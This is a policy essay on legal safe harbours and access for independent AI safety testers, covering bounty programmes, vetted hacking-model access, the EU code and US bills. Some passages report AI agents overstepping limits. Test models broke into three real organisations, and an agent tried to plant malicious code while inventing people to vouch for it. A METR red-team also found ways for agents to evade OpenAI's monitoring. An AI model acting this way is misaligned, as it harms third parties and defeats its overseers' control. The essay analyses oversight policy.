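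In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, for safety problems that are not security flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), it covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways of evading account bans, but OpenAI does not promise in the announcement that people who find them will keep their own accounts. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

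Google's dedicated programme for AI flaws also excludes jailbreaks, along with prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Google still encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its main bounty programme and asks researchers to report them by email. The programme's safe harbour protects people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities, so the company has kept the discretion that Longpre and his co-authors criticised in 2024. However, it says that it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, and that later policy changes will not affect flaws they have already disclosed.

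One of those rules requires researchers to comply with all applicable federal, state and local laws. The US removed a similar condition from its copyright exemption for security research in 2021. A company is unlikely to enforce such a condition against a researcher who has helped it, but could enforce it against one it wanted to silence.

Anthropic's promise also covers only legal action, so the company can still close a researcher's account. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose flaws, but it asks them to tell nobody else until it has confirmed in writing that they may, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation.

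People who want to be paid for jailbreaks can apply to private programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions, and test them on questions about biological threats. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 and gives participants free access to a model for testing.

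Both programmes require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may say that they took part, but they need the company's consent to publish any jailbreak they found, even one it has already fixed. There is good reason for secrecy while a method of extracting biological weapons advice still works. That reason is much weaker after the company has fixed the flaw, when other researchers could learn from it and the public could judge how serious it was. The agreement also covers details of the safeguards and the models, so a tester who believes that a company has exaggerated the strength of its safeguards may be unable to say so.

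### Vetted access to hacking models

In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also began giving some defenders access to models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. Ordinary users often can't get a model to write a working attack, even for use on their own network, because the model can't verify that the network is theirs. The companies try to solve this problem by vetting users before giving them access.

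| Programme | Who can apply | Published checks | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Daybreak Blue** | Adults with an eligible paid plan, companies and governments | Individuals must prove their identity and use a physical security key | People who work anonymously |
| **OpenAI Daybreak Red** | Businesses | Stronger verification and access controls | Individuals, apart from some exceptions |
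| **Google Fairwind** | Organisations, through Google's cloud business | Background checks on security history and ethical record | People without a suitable organisation |
| **Anthropic Cyber Verification Program** | Users of paid plans | An application describing legitimate defensive work | Users of the free plan |

OpenAI's Blue and Red access levels differ greatly in what they allow. In August 2026 *Policy Pulse* reported that the standard version of an OpenAI model completed 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, or 2% with Blue access, while a specialised model available under Red completed 95%. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so a freelance tester with 20 years' experience may get much less help than a junior employee of an approved company. Blue is more useful for less advanced work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works.

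OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It warns that buying its services does not guarantee approval. Both OpenAI and Google describe what they check, and OpenAI gives individuals a step-by-step list of requirements, so *Policy Pulse*'s complaint in September that neither company had published its eligibility criteria now seems too strong. But neither explains how it weighs the factors, so a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether the company made a mistake.

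Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* is meant for organisations that protect important services, such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies. These organisations may give access only to their internal security teams and must track what those employees do. Google permits academic research, so a university security laboratory might qualify, though an individual student could not apply.

Anthropic is the most open to individuals. Since October 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access, and people on cheaper paid plans can apply. An earlier version of the rules required applicants to let Anthropic retain their data, which could be a problem for a consultant whose clients demand confidentiality. Vetting can be quick. In a post on AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, one applicant described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved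 the same afternoon, although a single case is little evidence of how long others wait.

The companies have good reasons to check people. A model that can find and exploit flaws by itself would be at least as useful to a criminal as to a defender, and a company can act against a customer whose name it knows. It can also change its rules in a week, while a legislature might take years. But the checks also exclude honest people. *Policy Pulse* names independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software among those left out, and many companies depend on the volunteers' code.

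Vetted access is also a poor substitute for a legal exemption because it gives people a better tool but no permission to use it on anyone else's system. OpenAI's rules limit Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit authorisation to test. A researcher who suspects a flaw in a hospital's website, and has had no reply from the hospital, is in the same legal position with Daybreak as without it. The programme is also for testing software and networks with a model, and its terms don't clearly cover someone who wants to attack the model itself and publish its faults.

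### Anthropic's pause in outside testing

Anthropic paused outside tests of the hacking ability of unreleased models and also briefly stopped its own, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A September 2026 *Policy Pulse* headline made the pause sound broader, saying Anthropic had "paused external safety testing". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that some training stopped too. The outside tests have since resumed, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

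Anthropic stopped the tests because it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened during tests run with an outside firm, Irregular, and that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection when it needed several.

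These incidents are the best argument for letting the developer control access to unreleased models. An outside tester can make the same mistakes as a developer, and the people whose systems a model attacks have not agreed to the risk. A legal right to test unreleased models without the developer's agreement would be hard to defend unless the tester could contain the models.

However, a developer can also stop tests for bad reasons, and outsiders may not be able to tell when it does. Also in September, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from pre-release testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, whose earlier tests had embarrassed the company. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in those tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in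 a real software project and invented people to vouch for it. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the results did not reflect ordinary use.

Anthropic's own assessment found that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from about 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The improvement may well be real, but without the institute's tests, nobody outside the company had checked it in the same way before release. Even a government body with a good record of testing models therefore depends on the developer's cooperation.

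### The European code on retaliation

The European Union has asked developers for a stronger promise than most have offered on their own. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

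That chapter applies to the most capable models. Before releasing one, a company should normally have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. After release, it should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for research, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one shown to be safe.

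The company also agrees not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against those evaluators for testing its model or publishing their findings. The word "technical" presumably covers closing their accounts, so the code combines the two promises that Longpre and his co-authors proposed. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days.

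That deadline is much better than an open-ended duty to wait for written consent. The main weakness is that the company still chooses the evaluators. It has to publish suitable criteria, but someone who opens an ordinary account and writes a jailbreak does not count as an evaluator under the code. The protection therefore works best for established groups, which already have lawyers and contacts at the companies.

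Enforcement is also indirect. The European Commission can take a broken commitment into account when judging whether a company has complied with the AI Act, and its power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026. The code does not itself give a researcher the right to claim damages for a closed account. Still, a company that retaliated would have to explain why to a regulator, which is more than it would have to do if it broke a promise on its own website.

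### METR's access to OpenAI

The argument for cooperating with developers is that they can show testers things no outsider could find. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by METR in October 2026, describes three weeks of tests on the software OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, ran the tests with extensive access.

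They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

A legal exemption could have protected the two researchers from a lawsuit, but it would not have given them the access to OpenAI's internal systems that these findings required. OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing a test that was likely to find embarrassing gaps. The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on OpenAI wanting another test. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company never asks. The METR report is evidence that this doesn't always happen, since METR published unflattering findings.

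Two weeks before the report appeared, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with them. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

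The dispute is hard to judge from outside because the evidence is largely the two sides' accounts. OpenAI may be right that the former employees broke its rules. A company that lets evaluators into its systems has to control what information leaves them, especially if it could help someone steal a model or evade its safeguards, and an employee's good intentions don't make every disclosure safe. The former employees may also be right that the dismissals will discourage others. In a letter, they said they feared that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

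Either way, the dispute shows that all the promises described so far protect testers from the company but do not protect the employees who help them. A 2025 California law protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not appear to cover telling an outside evaluator. Employees often know which systems nobody is monitoring. If they are afraid to tell an evaluator, a three-week test may never reach those systems.

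## How would a legal exemption for AI testing have to be written?

An exemption would probably need different rules for different tests. A defence open to anyone suits people who write jailbreaks, as long as its conditions are clear. Tests that produce CSAM need a licence, and hacking tests need a rule that still requires compensation for the victim if a test gets out of control. No US bill from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine these rules. The main bills would give selected evaluators access to a developer's models and records, or give the developer immunity. None of them would protect an ordinary independent tester from lawsuits and criminal charges.

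### What lawmakers have proposed

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It covers one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had already released, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The draft would require every large developer of advanced models to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risks (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026).

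The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) limits that duty to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers that have spent at least $1 billion would need only a yearly audit. A licensed verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw the findings.

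The bill gives licensed verifiers immunity only from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A catastrophe means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Presumably this is meant to stop people from suing a verifier for missing a danger. The immunity wouldn't prevent a prosecution, or a claim over a smaller accident during a test, and it doesn't cover testers without a licence. The bill also lacks the earlier draft's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. That ban might have reassured employees who want to talk to evaluators.

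The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit or access duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks. Massachusetts may soon have such a duty. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state Senate voted in July to require independent tests of the most capable models. The provision is in the Senate's version of an economic development bill but not the House's. Negotiators were still talking on 3 December, and the bill lapses if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January.

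A state could probably still exempt testers from its own criminal law, because an exemption imposes no duty on developers. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing in a law on possessing CSAM, but Tech Policy Press points out that such state exemptions don't protect anyone from federal charges.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants outside testing to be compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they include tests by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, and evaluators inside each company with "roughly employee-like access". Anthropic has started working with such evaluators voluntarily. The outline goes further than the company's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for developers to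 engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Neither seems to offer legal protection to people who test without an invitation.

Some bills that use the language of safe harbours protect AI companies rather than the people who test their models. The Senate's RISE Act would give developers who meet its conditions immunity from civil suits over their models' errors. California's SB 813 would have set up voluntary testing panels and legally protected the companies that took part, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

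| Proposal | Legal protection for testers | Access for testers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act (US)** | Licensed verifiers only, for catastrophic losses | Yes, for auditors and licensed verifiers | Introduced in July |
| **Massachusetts Senate provision** | None reported | Yes, through compulsory tests | In negotiation |
| **California SB 813** | None; protects developers | Only if the developer volunteers | Stalled in 2025 |
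| **RISE Act (US)** | None; protects developers | No | Introduced in the Senate |
| **PROACTIV AI Data Act (US)** | Civil immunity for screening training data, not for testing models | No | No progress since July 2025 |
| **Amodei's outline** | None reported | Yes, including from inside the company | Not a bill |
| **UK technology testing defence** | Named testers, against criminal charges | No | In force, but needs regulations |
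| **UK hacking defence** | Accredited people who only scan | No | Not yet in a bill |
| **EU code of practice** | A promise not to retaliate against chosen evaluators | Yes | Voluntary, in use |

Federal bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. California and dozens of countries are also among those that want compulsory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), but immunity for independent testers doesn't have comparable support.

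### Who and what the law would cover

The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) reproduces one of the few attempts to word an exemption for AI research, which the council was trying to persuade the Copyright Office to grant. The proposed wording covered good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs", either on a machine the researcher had lawfully acquired or with the permission of the system's operator. Read literally, this would not have helped someone who tests a company's hosted chatbot without the company's consent, although supporters complained mostly about hosted models. To cover such testing, a new law would have to state that an ordinary user account is enough.

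The council's list of purposes is a good starting point because it goes beyond security, and decrypting a model to look for bias probably still breaks section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. But the council kept the restrictive word "solely" and required researchers to use the results primarily to make the AI system more trustworthy. A better version would drop "solely" and add "or to inform the people it affects".

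Lawmakers can base an exemption on what testers do or on who they are. Conduct is the fairer basis for most work, since a jailbreak found by a hobbyist is as useful to the public as one found by a professor. Credentials make more sense where believing the wrong person would cause harm that a court can't undo. For CSAM tests, Riana Pfefferkorn has suggested limiting immunity to people who work for a company or have a contract with it, so that offenders can't pose as safety staff.

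The law also has to list the acts it permits. Prompting and automated queries are easy to include. Opening a second account after a ban is harder to include because the company has told the tester to stay out, although a new account may be the only way to finish a study. The law should name every statute it overrides, including state ones. It should also state that it doesn't make any other testing illegal, which would answer Shira Perlmutter's worry that an exemption might imply that it does.

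An exemption would need a separate rule for publication. US copyright law lets researchers break a digital lock but not supply the tool for breaking it. A jailbreak prompt is both the test and the tool, so a law that protected only the act of typing it would let a researcher find a flaw but not show anyone how it works. The law could let researchers publish prompts after a fixed delay, but not the most dangerous answers. Other researchers can check a prompt that produces nerve-agent instructions without reading those instructions in a journal. A prompt that still works after the delay is a harder case. For weapons risks, the law might let a public agency extend the delay, but not the company that made the model.

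### What testers would have to do in return

Testers should have to report flaws to both the developer and a public agency, within a time limit that starts when they learn of the problem. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel through which anyone could report a critical safety incident, but officials would have to review only the reports from developers. An ordinary jailbreak wouldn't count as an incident. Nor would a model deceiving its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, which is useful for evaluators because nobody would have to report a successful test as an emergency.

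Developers also need to be able to warn each other about jailbreaks that work on several models. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks in good faith. It would also let them agree to limit AI testing or evaluation if doing so reduces those risks and they notify the Attorney General first. A law meant to protect testers should leave out this permission to limit testing, or at least stop companies from using it against outside testers.

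For most outputs, a sensible rule would let testers keep a log and enough proof to show the flaw. Illegal images need stricter controls, and the exemption has to protect everyone who handles the images. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (BillTrack50, 2025), which passed the Senate in May 2026, is a possible model. The bill would protect cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store child sexual abuse material for law enforcement agencies, if they meet security requirements and have a contract with the agency. The same approach could cover a tester's server company and the engineer who receives the results.

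An exemption should treat punishment and compensation separately. A tester who took reasonable care might deserve protection from prison, but a stranger whose computer was damaged by the test should still be able to recover the cost. Companies have a weaker claim to compensation when the only harm is embarrassment. To stop companies from suing over embarrassment alone, the law would have to override terms of service as well as hacking and copyright claims. It could still let companies enforce confidentiality agreements with former staff.

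Account suspensions are difficult to regulate because a company has to act quickly when someone seems to be building a weapon, so prohibiting them would be unwise. The law could instead require the kind of appeal that Longpre and his co-authors proposed, with a stated reason for the suspension and a decision within, say, ten working days. This would be a small burden for large developers, though a small company might reasonably ask for longer.

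### Three projects under three designs

A legal exemption for AI testing could be written as a purpose test, a licence or a conditional defence. Suppose all three covered the same offences and blocked the same lawsuits. The purpose test would exempt anyone acting in good faith to find harmful faults. The licence would exempt only testers named by a regulator. The conditional defence would be open to anyone who followed published rules on reporting, data and containment, but a tester facing charges would have to show that they had followed them.

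| Project | Purpose test | Licence | Conditional defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A student publishes jailbreaks** | Probably works, but leaves her unsure | Fails: she is unlikely to get one | Works if she can publish after a fixed delay |
| **A charity tests for CSAM** | Fails: offenders could claim the same purpose | Works if it covers hosts and recipients | Weak: it helps only after a charge |
| **A contractor's test escapes** | Fails: it excuses carelessness | Fails: it doesn't cover the outsider's server | Works if it requires care and leaves the victim a claim |

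A graduate student finds 30 prompts that get a popular chatbot to write phishing emails and racist abuse. The company closes her account halfway through the study, so she opens another. She reports the prompts when she finishes and publishes them 90 days later, with the code that ran them.

The purpose test would probably protect her, because her notes and report show what she was trying to do. But her university's lawyers couldn't be certain beforehand, and the company could argue that she mainly wanted attention. A licence wouldn't help her, because a regulator would be unlikely to name a student with no track record, and by the time it did, the company might have changed the model. The conditional defence suits her best, because she can plan to meet a deadline and keep proof that she did. It would no longer protect her if she needed the company's consent to publish, or if a second account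 disqualified her.

The charity wants to know whether a downloadable image model can produce CSAM. It plans to run 2,000 prompts on a rented server, classify the results with software, and tell the developer which safeguards failed.

Indirect tests may not show whether a model can produce sexual images of children. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to generate both children and nude adults can combine the two. Removing one of those subjects from the training data may not prevent this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Tech Policy Press that in preliminary tests her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

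A purpose test would be the wrong design, even though the charity's good purpose is obvious, because a collector could write the same test plan. Police could not tell the two apart until the images existed. The conditional defence is somewhat better, since investigators can check whether someone stored the images securely and deleted them on time. However, the charity's staff would risk long prison sentences if a court found their paperwork inadequate, and few trustees would agree to that.

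A licence works because the charity knows before it begins what it is legally allowed to do. But the details could still keep it from testing. Under Pfefferkorn's limit, the charity could test only if a company hired it, and a developer that feared the result could decline. Thorn depends on partners who can legally handle the material, and its engineers wait for them to report how its models performed. David Rust-Smith, one of those engineers, said Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

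In the last project, a developer hires a small firm to measure how well a model can attack a simulated company network. The firm misconfigures a gateway, and the model gets onto the internet, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face. The model breaks into a delivery company's server, copies some passwords and crashes the booking system, which costs the company $200,000.

The purpose test would excuse the firm however careless it had been, leaving the delivery company to bear the loss. A licence would cover attacks on the simulated network but not the attack on the delivery company, for which the firm most needs protection. The firm's best defence to a hacking charge would still be that it never meant the model to enter the delivery company's systems. The immunity in the FRONTIER Act wouldn't help with a $200,000 loss even if the firm were a licensed verifier, though it might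 help with a billion-dollar one.

The conditional defence is the best fit, but the containment rule needs careful wording. *Policy Pulse* reported that after the Hugging Face breach, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommended that hacking evaluations have no outbound connection and no working passwords for real systems. If the law required perfect isolation, the firm would lose its defence because of the same isolation failure that made it need one. A better condition would require the firm to check the isolation before each run, monitor the model, stop the test at the first sign of escape and warn the victim promptly. The delivery company could still claim its $200,000, so the firm would need insurance or a promise from the developer to pay.

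### Open to anyone, or only to vetted bodies?

Supporters of an open rule argue that the number and variety of testers matter. In a policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists urged Congress to protect independent researchers. It argued that small company teams can't examine every risk of a general-purpose model, while thousands of university researchers are eager to try. The best argument for an open rule, though, is that testers who need permission have a reason to soften their findings.

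Governments can also be unreliable gatekeepers. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 public evaluations when the US government told it in June 2026 to stop publishing them. The center's joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would publish the report from its own verifier and could remove trade secrets and details of its safeguards, although officials could challenge a redaction. If the law allows it, an independent researcher can publish without asking anyone.

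Supporters of an open exemption accept that it needs limits. The Hacking Policy Council copied the safeguards in the existing copyright exemption for security research and left liability under other laws unchanged. An open exemption also wouldn't give anyone the kind of access METR had at OpenAI.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Supporters of licensing argue that a licence backed by law would give testers a right to that access and could attract money and skilled people. It would also let the state check storage, staff and containment before a dangerous test, while there is still time to prevent harm.

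But according to the same article, nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. Regulators would therefore be licensing methods before anyone knows which ones work. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by requiring officials to revoke a licence when technology overtakes the verifier's methods, which depends on having officials who can tell when that has happened. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce them, such rules are "just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, replied in effect that relying on private verifiers is less risky than not relying on them.

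The case for an open exemption seems stronger for ordinary jailbreaks, because a bad tester can do little that any other user couldn't. The case for licensing is much stronger for tests involving CSAM or unreleased models. Congress could pass both, since a licence mainly gives testers access and an open exemption mainly gives them legal protection. But once licensed testers exist, companies and prosecutors may treat everyone else as suspect. A law that created a licence could guard against this by stating that lacking one is not evidence of bad faith.
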